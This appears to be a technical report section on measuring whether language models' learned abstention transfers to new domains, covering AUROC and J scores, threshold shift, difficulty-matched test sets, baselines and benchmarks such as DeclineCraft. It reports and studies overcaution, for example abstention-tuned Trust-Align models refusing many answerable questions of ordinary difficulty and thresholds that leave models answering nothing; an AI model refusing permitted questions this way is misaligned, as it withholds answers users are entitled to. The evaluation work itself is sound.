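A random ranking of a large test set has an average precision about equal to the model's base accuracy. A score of 0.70 is no better than chance if the model answers 70% of the questions correctly, but very good if it answers 30% correctly. The early claim that refusal is a transferable "meta-skill" rested on average precision, so this problem applies to it. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) corrects for chance by subtracting the base rate and dividing by one minus the base rate, so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores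 1.

The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. Suppose each wrong answer in the first example appears three times in the test set, at the same place in the ranking. The model separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as before, but base accuracy falls from 50% to 25%.

| | Original set | Three times as many wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 50% | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
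| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Average precision, corrected for chance | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Only AUROC stays the same, because it is computed by comparing known with unknown questions and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. This makes it the safest of these scores for comparing domains. An evaluator who has only a published AUGRC and the base accuracy can calculate AUROC from the formula above.

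AUROC still omits information a deployer needs. It weights every misordered pair equally, wherever the pair falls in the ranking. In the earlier comparison, ranking A has the higher AUROC, but at 30% coverage one in three of its answers is wrong, while ranking B makes no errors. AUROC also ignores base accuracy, as Jaeger and colleagues objected, so any results table should report both. Pooling easy and hard subjects can raise AUROC, just as it raises *J*. And because AUROC depends only on the order of the questions, it doesn't show where the model starts to refuse.

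### The ranking can transfer when the threshold doesn't

A stable AUROC shows that the model still ranks known questions above unknown ones in the new domain. A deployer usually also wants to know whether a threshold chosen in the training domain will still deliver the accuracy it was chosen for. It often won't, even if the ranking is unchanged, because accuracy when answering also depends on base accuracy. In terms of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong):

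- odds that a given answer is right = *a*/(1 − *a*) × *h*/*f*

Suppose the model from the d′ example, whose confidence follows two bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart, has a threshold that gives 90% accuracy on the questions it answers in a domain where it knows 70% of the answers. Suppose it then moves to a domain where it knows 30%, with both curves and the threshold unchanged.

| | Training domain | New domain |
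|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 70% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Coverage at the original threshold | 57% | 35% |
| Accuracy at the original threshold | 90% | 62% |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy, with a new threshold | 57% | 7% |

The model refuses more questions in the new domain, as it should, but not nearly enough to keep its accuracy. A new threshold would restore 90% accuracy, but the model would then refuse 93% of the questions.

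The abstention threshold is part of the trained weights, so anyone who uses an abstention-trained model in a new domain inherits this problem.

### Kamath and colleagues' test of domain shift

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested both ranking and thresholds on BERT-base, a small model that predates chat models. They trained it on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by selecting a phrase from a supplied passage. They then tested it on mixtures of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other datasets. Every question had an answer in its dataset's key.

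The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right, but only 40–48% on four of the other five datasets and 18% on SearchQA. Refusing every unfamiliar question would therefore have discarded many correct answers.

The simplest confidence score was MaxProb, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. Kamath and colleagues compared it with a calibrator, a small separate classifier trained to predict whether an answer was right from the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained one version of the calibrator on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus examples from an outside dataset different from the one used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 pairings of outside datasets.

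| | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Exposure to one outside dataset improved results on another, but all three methods still fell far short of a perfect ranking, especially at the stricter target.

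MaxProb's weakness was that the same score corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. At a score of 0.6, an answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. When Kamath and colleagues tested on SQuAD alone or outside data alone, MaxProb ranked answers almost as well as the calibrator, so it failed mainly when one threshold was applied to both.

Part of the calibrator's advantage probably came from recognising what kind of data a question came from. Passage length differs a lot between the datasets, and removing it from the calibrator's inputs reduced coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage length is useful when a system answers questions from a mix of datasets, but it would not help within a dataset whose passages are all about the same length.

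The experiment also gives a reason not to use unanswerable questions as a substitute test. Training BERT on a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions hardly changed its selective performance on the mixtures. Refusing at low confidence was barely better at identifying unanswerable questions than always predicting the more common label.

### Ranking tests on language models

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state a numerical confidence after each answer. They compared a reward for correct answers, a reward for both correct answers and calibrated confidence, and a reward for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The next table shows the models trained on HotpotQA, with averages over two versions of HotpotQA and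 six outside datasets.

| | AURC, in-domain | Accuracy at 10% / 50% coverage, in-domain | AURC, outside | Accuracy at 10% / 50% coverage, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 46.0% / 37.8% | 0.44 | 59.1% / 54.9% |
| Correctness reward | 0.56 | 45.5% / 41.8% | 0.47 | 52.6% / 53.1% |
| Calibration reward | 0.51 | 53.5% / 50.4% | 0.46 | 53.5% / 55.3% |
| Ranking reward | 0.44 | 66.0% / 57.2% | 0.41 | 62.0% / 59.5% |

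Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking skill transfers to new domains. The model trained with the ranking reward had the best AURC outside the training domain. Its overall accuracy was typically similar to that of the other two trained models, so its advantage over them probably reflects better ranking.

But AURC makes the transfer look more complete than it was. The ranking-trained model's score is better outside the training domain (0.41) than inside it (0.44), and the untrained model shows the same pattern even more strongly, so the outside datasets were probably easier. Accuracy at different coverage levels shows weaker transfer. Reducing coverage from 50% to 10% raised the ranking-trained model's accuracy by 8.8 points in-domain but only 2.5 points outside. The untrained model gained 4.2 points outside, so in this part of the curve, training did not make confidence more useful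 in new domains.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking, so a calibration curve from the new domain can't replace a ranking score. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the calibration reward produced the best-calibrated confidence but a worse AURC than the ranking reward. *CALIBER* (2026), which trained models on mathematics and tested them on science and trivia questions, found a similar trade-off between calibration and AUROC.

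Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, stretches or compresses all the scores without changing their order. It can correct where a threshold falls, but *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* points out that it cannot change the ranking. If AUROC has collapsed in a new domain, rescaling won't restore it.

### Threshold tests on language models

Most tests of carried-over thresholds have used separate confidence scores rather than refusals learned in training, and their results vary widely. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. Thresholds set on TriviaQA missed their target error rate on Natural Questions in all four runs. In each of two transfers between datasets for finding names in text, the thresholds missed their target in five of six runs. Between 40% and 84% of the models'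 outputs on the new datasets were wrong before any were withheld, so a large drop in accuracy was likely whether or not the ranking got worse.

A threshold can also be too cautious. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that thresholds set on a multiple-choice exam dataset left Qwen and Gemma models answering no questions on ARC, a set of science questions. Transferring a threshold from Natural Questions to TriviaQA also left every question unanswered, but so did setting the threshold with TriviaQA's own labels. The paper concludes that thresholds can't move between these two datasets, but the method may simply have been unable to guarantee the target on TriviaQA.

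*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) shows why meeting an error target means little unless coverage is also reported. In one configuration, with thresholds set in-domain for a 5% error rate, the model never exceeded that rate in 27 tests on shifted data because it answered nothing. With a 10% target, coverage was 35% on the shifted data, compared with 55% in-domain. The error rate averaged 5.3%, but it exceeded 10% in four of the 27 tests.

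Some thresholds do carry over well. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual texts, and error rates stayed broadly near their targets on FactScore, another benchmark of this kind. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reduced the number of frames a model saw from each video from 18 to six. At the same threshold, the model's error rate stayed at about 9%, while coverage fell from 64% to 54%. A threshold should behave this way when questions get harder, but showing fewer frames of the same videos is a much milder change than switching to a new subject.

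Small samples can make a threshold look unreliable even when the domain stays the same. Luo and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,272 validation questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and applied them to 1,273 test questions from the same set, aiming for 75% accuracy. The calibration-trained model fell from 81.0% to 72.2%, while the ranking-trained model stayed at 78.9%. They attribute this to a difference in how well the methods generalise, but the calibration-trained model answered only 1.4% of the test questions, or about 18. Its score corresponds to 13 right answers, and one more would have put it above the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing a threshold from a sample can by itself lead to a missed target, and proposes a correction.

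An evaluator who wants to set a new threshold therefore needs enough labelled questions from the new domain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* found that 25 were too few to guarantee an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, even if the model made no errors on them. A model with a true error rate of 10% has a 7% chance of getting 25 answers right in a row, and the chance drops below 5% at 29. The model must answer all 29 questions, so a model with 20% coverage would need about 145 labelled questions, and more if it got any of the 29 wrong.

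## Building a held-out set of matched difficulty

A harder test changes most scores even if the model decides what to refuse exactly as before. An evaluator can remove much of this effect by comparing scores on questions that are equally hard for the model.

### The procedure

1. Sample several answers to every question in both domains from the starting model, with refusals forbidden.
2. Record the share of correct answers for each question. This is its success rate.
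3. Sort the questions of both domains into bins, such as easy, middle and hard, using the same cut-offs.
4. Subsample or reweight the new domain so that each bin has the same share as in-domain.
5. Run the tuned model, with and without permission to refuse, and compute the scores on the matched set.

The difficulty bins are based on the starting model so that the same bins work for every model tuned from it. Whether a question counts as known still depends on the tuned model's forced answers. If tuning made the model forget more in one domain than in the other, matching bins are no longer equally hard, so the evaluator should also compare the tuned model's forced accuracy between the two domains in each bin.

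Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Bin | In-domain share | New-domain share | In-domain refusals | New-domain refusals | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 20% | 10% | 12% | 3.00 |
| Middle | 25% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Hard | 15% | 55% | 70% | 72% | 0.27 |

Each question's weight is its difficulty bin's share of the in-domain set divided by that bin's share of the new-domain set. Without weights, the refusal rate rises from 25% in-domain to 52% in the new domain. With them, the new-domain rate is 0.60 × 12% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.15 × 72%, or 28%. Harder questions account for 24 of the 27 points, and slightly more refusals within each bin account for the other three. A model that refuses 52% of the questions in every bin stays at 52% whatever the weights.

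A refusal rate on the matched set close to the in-domain rate isn't enough to show transfer, because a model that refused 28% of every bin at random could also produce it. The evaluator also needs to check that refusals rise from the easiest bin to the hardest, and to compute *J* on the matched set. Suppose that forced answers are right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time in the three bins, and that within each bin the model refuses known and unknown questions equally often.

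| | In-domain | New domain, raw | New domain, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 68% | 36% | 68% |
| Refusals | 25% | 52% | 28% |
| Accuracy when answering | 76% | 52% | 77% |
| *J* | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| *J* of a blanket refuser | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subsampling gives the same expected result as reweighting but discards data. If 200 of the new domain's 1,000 questions are easy, the largest subsample with the right mix has 200 easy, 83 middle and 50 hard questions. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 but counts each easy question three times as much as before, and the result is about as precise as one from 480 equally weighted questions. Subsampling is still convenient when the scoring software doesn't accept weights.

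### Measuring difficulty

Some ways to estimate difficulty take less compute than repeated sampling, but they don't measure the same thing. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of economics exam tasks from 1 to 10. The models could pick out the hardest tasks, but among the rest their ratings barely tracked their own success.

Another way to measure difficulty is to count how many other models fail a question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty this way and notes that the result depends on which models are compared. This measure is a reasonable fallback when the starting model is unavailable, as it often is for commercial systems.

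Human results provide a measure of difficulty that is independent of any model. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports a human test of GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match the arithmetic benchmark GSM8k. Volunteers had 15 minutes with each set and solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses the error rates of a nationwide group of exam candidates, and argues that measuring difficulty from models' answers is circular if the aim is to explain those same answers.

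That objection matters for a study of whether models fail on the same questions as people. But a test of abstention has to hold the tested model's error rate constant, so that model's own success rate is the right measure of difficulty. The evaluator can avoid the circularity by using one set of samples to sort the questions by difficulty and another to decide which ones count as known.

The success rate is also more informative than a single verdict per question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes it from majority voting, which marks a question as solved if the most common answer is right. A question the model gets right 60% of the time could then count the same as one it always gets right. For factual questions, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) offers four levels. The top level contains questions the model always gets right when it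 picks its most likely words, and the bottom level contains questions it never gets right, even in random samples.

The number of samples needed depends on how many questions lie near a cut-off. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied 1,023 mathematics problems and labelled a problem hard if a small Qwen model solved it at most 10% of the time. They then estimated how well two independent rounds of sampling would agree, measured as the share of problems labelled hard in either round that were labelled hard in both.

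| Samples per problem | Agreement between two rounds |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |

An evaluator who only wants bins of comparable difficulty can use fewer than 242 runs per question, because each bin's average difficulty matters more than any one question's label. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measures the difficulty of SimpleQA questions with 20 runs each, shuffling the answer options between runs.

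The samples for each problem should also be pooled into a single estimate of its difficulty. When Chakma and colleagues pooled 128 samples per problem, agreement between two rounds was 0.88. When they split the same number into four blocks and counted a problem as hard only if it was hard in all four, agreement dropped to 0.79. They also found that repeated failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Of 218 problems excluded because the model had earned no reward on them in at least one training run, 116 were solved at least once in 128 later samples.

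### Lucky hard questions

Errors in the estimated success rates don't simply cancel out, because the new domain has more hard questions that the model could answer correctly by luck. Suppose both domains contain 1,000 four-option questions, in the same 60/25/15 and 20/25/55 proportions as before. The starting model's true success rate is 90% on easy questions, 50% on middle ones and 25% on hard ones, where it is guessing. The evaluator takes only four samples per question and puts a question in the easy bin if at least three are right.

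| Questions placed in the easy bin | In-domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Truly easy | 569 | 190 |
| Truly middle | 78 | 78 |
| Truly hard | 8 | 28 |
| Success rate on fresh samples | 84% | 73% |
| Refusals by a model that behaves identically in both domains | 14% | 22% |

For the last row, the model refuses 10% of truly easy, 35% of truly middle and 70% of truly hard questions in both domains. It still appears to refuse far more easy questions in the new domain, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that training had made it overcautious there.

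In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) use two piles of coins to illustrate the problem. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads every time, their results match those of the rigged coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

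Engstrom and colleagues found this bias in ImageNet-v2, a replica of the image dataset ImageNet. Its builders had tried to match the two sets by selecting new pictures according to how many annotators agreed with the label, but image classifiers scored 11.7 points lower on the replica. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators judge each picture, agreement was 85.2% on the original pictures and 80.7% on the new ones. In the earlier measurements, it had been 71% on the original pictures and 73% on the new ones. Adjusting for the new measurements reduced the accuracy gap to 5.7 points, and correcting for their remaining noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

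Their simple model of the bias gives an idea of how many samples would be enough. It assumes that the target set is slightly easier than the pool of candidates, whose true success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. With *n* samples per question, the matched set behaves like a mixture:

- share that resembles the target = *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*)
- share that resembles the unfiltered pool = (*α* + *β*)/(*n* + *α* + *β*)

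If *α* and *β* are both 2, a broad spread around 50%, the first share is 67% with eight samples and 91% with 40. More samples reduce the bias but never fully remove it.

To detect the bias, the evaluator can split each question's samples. With 16 samples, eight decide the question's bin and the other eight measure the bin's success rate. The first eight can't be reused for the check because they made a hard question look easy. In the example above, the fresh samples would give 84% and 73%, showing that the match had failed. The evaluator can fix this by taking more samples, or by raising the new domain's cut-off for the easy bin until the fresh success rates agree and then confirming the match on another batch.

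### Bins that don't overlap

If the new domain has no easy questions, reweighting can't fill the gap. The evaluator can compare the domains only on middle and hard questions, and should say that the result covers only those. A nearly empty bin is almost as bad, because the matched refusal rate then depends heavily on a few questions. If 20 of 1,000 new-domain questions are easy, compared with 60% of in-domain questions, each of the 20 gets a weight of 30, and together they determine 60% of the matched refusal rate.

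Dropping questions until the sets match can also change what the test measures. In a separate analysis, Chakma and colleagues compared easy and hard problems using the same number of correct solutions for each. Only 28 of the 71 hard problems had the required 11 correct solutions, and these were necessarily among the easier of the hard problems. Chakma and colleagues therefore present the result as a check on that subset, not as a corrected figure for all 71.

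Wide bins can also hide a difference in difficulty. In a bin that runs from 0% to 20% success, the in-domain questions might cluster near 15% and the new ones near 2%. The check on fresh samples also exposes this problem. Narrower bins reduce it, but they need more samples per question and leave fewer questions in each bin.

### Equal success, different questions

Two sets can be equally hard for a model and still differ in other ways that affect refusals. The easiest difference to correct for is the effect of guessing. If *p* is the success rate and *g* is the chance of a correct guess, the corrected rate is (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), so 40% on four-option questions is equivalent to 20% on open-ended ones. Using the same question format in both domains is simpler.

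Questions that share a format can still differ in difficulty. The questions in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) all follow one template, "Name one X that satisfies Y". Models were close to perfect on questions about languages and rivers but did much worse on those about regions and awards.

Length and familiarity are harder to match because they often vary with the topic. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) acknowledges that its two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity, and that its analysis can't separate their effects. An evaluator with enough questions can match on two properties at once, for example by splitting each difficulty bin into questions about well-known and obscure subjects.

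That division also directly tests whether the model refuses questions because they look unfamiliar. Within one bin, the model should be about equally likely to be right on well-known and obscure subjects, which the forced answers can confirm. If it still refuses the obscure ones much more often, familiarity is affecting its refusals more than can be explained by how well familiarity predicts its errors.

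A matched *J*, like one from a pooled test set, can come entirely from differences between easy and hard questions. In the first example, these differences produced the whole *J* of about 0.3, so evaluators should also compute *J* within bins.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares confidence scores at matched difficulty, over nine benchmarks and four models. It measures a question's difficulty by how many of the other three models solved it. When the researchers compared only pairs of attempts at equally difficult questions, the AUROC of the models' stated confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.74, and that of the paper's own method, which uses a record of the model's past attempts, fell from 0.84 to 0.79. Both scores therefore kept most of their ability to separate correct from incorrect attempts. However, three other models give only four levels of difficulty, and questions within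 a level can still differ a good deal.

### The objection that users will meet the hard questions

A deployer might reasonably object that matching removes what makes the new domain hard. If 55% of users' questions are hard, a result from a set with 15% hard questions doesn't reflect what those users will experience.

Evaluators should report both the raw and the matched results, because they are useful for different decisions. In the first example, the raw figures show a deployer that the model will refuse 52% of questions and be right on 52% of the rest. The deployer may well decide that this isn't good enough, even though the model selects what to refuse as well as it did in training. The matched figures show a developer that more abstention training is unlikely to help much and that the model mainly needs to know more about the subject.

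Reweighting in the other direction addresses much of the objection. If the evaluator weights the in-domain refusal rates by the new domain's mix of difficulty, the expected refusal rate is 0.20 × 10% + 0.25 × 35% + 0.55 × 70%, or 49%, compared with the actual rate of 52%. This comparison keeps the hard questions that users will ask and still shows that the model behaves almost as it did in training.

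The direction of matching matters most when the model's discrimination fails only on hard questions. Matching to the in-domain mix gives those questions 15% of the weight, so the model could look better than users would find it. A table of results by difficulty bin prevents this and lets readers apply whatever mix they expect.

It also helps to vary difficulty while keeping the subject fixed, because the difficulty of the training data can alter results on its own. Zhou and colleagues did this with the easy and hard versions of TimeQA, a set of questions about time. In one comparison, a small Qwen model trained on the hard version with supervised fine-tuning scored 2.17 points higher for exactly correct answers on the easy version than one trained on the easy version.

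### Answerable and unanswerable questions from one process

Difficulty matching works for questions with answers, but unanswerable questions have a success rate near zero, so almost no answerable questions match them. A model may also recognise unanswerable questions by their odd wording. The evaluator can instead generate answerable and unanswerable questions in the same domain by the same process, so that they differ as little as possible except in whether the model could know the answer.

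One way to match difficulty is to write questions in pairs, one that the model should answer and one on which it should abstain. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) creates such pairs by changing one slot in a query, with 128 test pairs for each kind of abstention it studies. But such an edit often leaves a gap that a careful reader can see.

DeclineCraft, the Minecraft benchmark that Thakur and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids this by splitting questions by date. The researchers saved 2,642 pages of the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025, and 170 pages that players created after that date. They excluded older pages that were updated later. Models can search only the old pages.

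For each question, a language model first uses the old pages to write a scenario of about 30 words, such as a player jumping a fence on horseback. The program then searches for passages related to the scenario, using the old pages for an answerable question and the later pages for an unanswerable one. It picks a fact that the comparison passages don't contain and has the model write a question about it. One unanswerable question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the old pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

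A second model checked every candidate question. It rejected answerable questions if the old pages did not support the answer, and unanswerable questions if the old pages did support an answer. The researchers reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 that contained made-up items or events. They also limited how many questions could come from one page. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

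They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of question using only their words. Its AUROC was 0.57 with the names of game items and features removed, close to the 0.5 of a random guess, and 0.80 with the names included. Names therefore help distinguish the two kinds much more than phrasing does. A model could do well by refusing any question with a name it doesn't recognise. That is sensible for new items, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell when it lacks a fact about a familiar one.

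The researchers also used the models' scores without passages to check whether any model had already learned about the later features. The best score, about a fifth, came from GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends in June 2024, before any of the later pages existed. Every other model scored lower, so there is no sign of a leak. A leak is still possible, because a model that guesses badly could have seen a few of the pages and still scored lower than GPT-OSS 120B.

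Removing the scenarios raised ten models' correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.9% to 57.4%, while they attempted nearly as many answerable ones. Supplying five passages had a much larger effect. Across 40 combinations of model and setting, it raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and attempts at answerable questions from 90.6% to 97.3%. Letting the models search up to two more times reduced correct abstention to 46.4%. An evaluator who compares two domains should therefore use the same search method in both.

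The ranking also depends on what counts as a correct abstention. Thakur and colleagues don't count a reply that the item doesn't exist, because the model can't know that from old pages. Under this rule, Command A abstains correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If such replies counted, the figures would be 72.0% and 73.9%.

### Three abstention-tuned models on Minecraft

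Thakur and colleagues tested three models trained to abstain and the Qwen2.5 models they were tuned from. The next table gives *J* for the whole benchmark, counting answerable questions as known and unanswerable ones as unknown. Any reply other than an abstention counts as an attempt, including a denial that an item exists.

| | Attempts, answerable | Attempts, unanswerable | *J* | d′ | Answer accuracy |
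|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untuned | 97.6%* | 64.3% | 0.33 | 1.61 | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 10.7% | 0.33 | 1.08 | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 95.7%* | 43.0% | 0.53 | 1.89 | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 10.3% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.9% | 24.3% | 0.52 | 1.40 | not published |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 12.3% | 0.61 | 1.78 | 44.9% |

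\* Calculated by dividing accuracy on all answerable questions by accuracy on those attempted.

Training raised Trust-Align 3B's correct abstention by 54 points but cut its attempts at answerable questions by the same amount, so *J* did not change. The larger Trust-Align model's correct abstention rose by 33 points, but its attempts at answerable questions fell by 53, so its *J* fell from 0.53 to 0.32. d′ fell for both models, which suggests that training did more than move the threshold. This inference is tentative because d′ relies on a bell-curve assumption and is sensitive to small errors when a model attempts nearly everything.

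Trust-Align's rule of answering only from supplied documents doesn't fully explain the drop in attempts. The search returned the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the rule perfectly could have attempted about that many.

The other models' results also confirm that Trust-Align 3B mostly refused questions of ordinary difficulty. Those models averaged 65.7% accuracy on the answerable questions it refused and about 72% on those it attempted.

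Abstain-R1 is the exception, since its *J* and d′ are both higher than the untuned model's with the same prompt. The developers' test set, Abstain-Test, came largely from the same process as the training questions, so the Minecraft result is better evidence that some of the skill carried over to an unfamiliar domain.

These values of *J* measure how well a model separates old features of the game from new ones. The earlier estimate of about 0.13 for both Trust-Align models, which uses only the answerable questions, comes closer to measuring how well they separate questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. The benchmark also has no comparison set drawn from the models' training material, so an evaluator can't use it to measure how much discrimination the models lost when moved to Minecraft. The evaluator would need to build that set with the same search method and prompt,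 and match its answerable questions to the Minecraft ones by difficulty.

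## Baselines, controls and sample size

An evaluator can't tell whether a *J* of 0.35 in a new domain is good without knowing what the model scored there before training, what a system with no knowledge of its own limits would score, and how much the figure would vary with a different sample of questions.

The numbers below are invented.

| | *J*, training domain | *J*, new domain |
|---|---|---|
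| Random refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Untuned model, allowed to say "I don't know" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model tuned on the same data without refusals | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Classifier that sees only topic and wording | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Abstention-tuned model | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Training raised *J* by 0.30 in the training domain and by 0.05 in the new one, so only a sixth of the improvement carried over. The tuned model's scores alone would suggest more transfer, because its *J* in the new domain is more than half its *J* in the training domain, but the untuned model already had a *J* of 0.30 in the new domain.

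### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out if the tuned model does better |
|---|---|
| Random refusal at the observed rate | The model refuses without regard to what it knows |
| Refusing everything | The score simply rewards refusal |
| Untuned model told it may say "I don't know" | A prompt would have done as well |
| Model tuned on the same data without refusals | Any fine-tuning on this material would have done as well |
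| Classifier that sees only topic and wording | Surface cues are enough to produce the score |

A sixth comparison, with known questions close to the refused training material, shows whether the model has learned to refuse a whole topic.

An evaluator can calculate how a baseline that refuses every question would score on each metric in the report without running a model. If that baseline scores near the top on a metric, as it does on the refusal rate for unanswerable questions, the metric can't support a claim of transfer on its own.

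A single prompt gives the prompted model only one threshold. If the tuned model refuses 45% of questions and the prompted one 10%, a gap in *J* may only reflect that difference in refusal rate. It's better to try several prompts in the training domain, pick the one whose refusal rate is closest to the tuned model's, and use it unchanged in the new domain. Each model also needs its own forced-answer pass, since the models won't get the same questions right.

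Zhu and colleagues included both of these language-model baselines, but their copy tuned without refusals isn't an exact match for the refusal-tuned models. They trained it on the same number of randomly chosen examples from the same source, but trained the refusal-tuned models on four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer. The training questions therefore differed as well as the labels. Using identical questions with the true answers restored would fix that, but it would also train the copy on many facts it hadn't already learned, which can make it more likely to invent answers.

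Kang and colleagues avoided both problems by placing the refusals at random. This keeps the questions and the number of refusals the same but removes the link between refusing and not knowing the answer. If a model trained this way has the same *J* in the new domain as the properly trained one, the careful labelling did not help there.

### Shuffling the refusals

Random refusal has an expected *J* of 0, but any single random refuser will land a little above or below it. A permutation test shows how far:

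1. Keep each question's verdict, known or unknown, as it is.
2. Shuffle the decisions to answer or refuse among the questions of the domain, so that the refusal rate doesn't change.
3. Recompute *J*.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled *J* is at least as high as the real one.

In the earlier two-pass example, with 390 known questions, 610 unknown ones and 450 refusals, 95% of shuffles would give a *J* between about −0.06 and 0.06. The observed value was 0.36, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

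The shuffle has to stay within a domain, and preferably within a subject or difficulty bin. The model described earlier refused 10% of an easy set and 60% of a hard set, at random within each, and had a pooled *J* of 0.25. Shuffling across all 2,000 questions gives values within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.25 looks highly significant. Shuffling within each set preserves the two refusal rates, and the shuffled values then centre on 0.25, the observed value.

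A small *p*-value (the share of shuffles that do as well as the model) doesn't mean the effect is large. With enough questions, a *J* of 0.03 will produce a small *p*-value, and so will a bias in the procedure, such as a forcing prompt that makes refused questions look harder than they are.

Other checks can catch that kind of fault. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The earlier method it adapts also included positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. To run a null test for abstention, the evaluator can run one model twice and check that the two values of *J* agree within their error. For a positive control, the evaluator can take the forced answers, have a program refuse 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, and check that the scoring code returns a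 *J* of about 0.50.

### A classifier that never consults the model

Evaluators can measure how well surface cues alone predict when to abstain by training a small classifier on the questions and labels from abstention training. Its inputs are the subject, words and length of each question. They then apply the classifier to the new domain, with a cut-off that gives the same refusal rate as the tuned model, and compute its *J*.

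In the opening example, it scores 0.35 in the training domain, more than half the tuned model's score there, and 0.05 in the new domain. Cues learned in training therefore can't explain much of the tuned model's 0.35 in the new domain, but the untuned model's score of 0.30 there can explain much of it.

A second classifier, trained on some of the new domain's known and unknown questions and tested on the rest, is a harder baseline to beat. It shows how well a system could do there by learning the domain's surface cues. If the tuned model does no better, its *J* isn't evidence of self-knowledge. It doesn't prove that the model lacks self-knowledge either, because two systems can reach the same score in different ways.

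Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that models exploit the quirks of fixed datasets in this way, and they generate new test items for each evaluation. New items prevent a model from memorising the test, but items generated by a single procedure can still share patterns of phrasing, so the classifier remains worth running.

### Neighbouring questions that deserve an answer

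Suppose the training data contained many refusals about medieval Hungary because the model could answer few questions about it correctly. A model that learned to refuse questions it can't answer should still answer the ones it can about medieval Poland, whereas a model that learned to avoid medieval history will refuse those too.

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT around this distinction. They took 394 harmless concepts from YAGO, a database that arranges things in a hierarchy, and made models refuse questions about one concept at a time. If the target is "rivers", the model should also refuse questions about the Nile, which is below rivers in the hierarchy, but should answer questions about oceans, which are beside rivers, and bodies of water, which are above. *Generalisation* is the share of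 questions about lower concepts that the model refuses. *Specificity* is the share of questions about neighbouring and higher concepts that it doesn't refuse. SELECT has 30 test questions per concept, 11,820 in all, and another 3,120 about 156 combinations such as dumping plastics in rivers.

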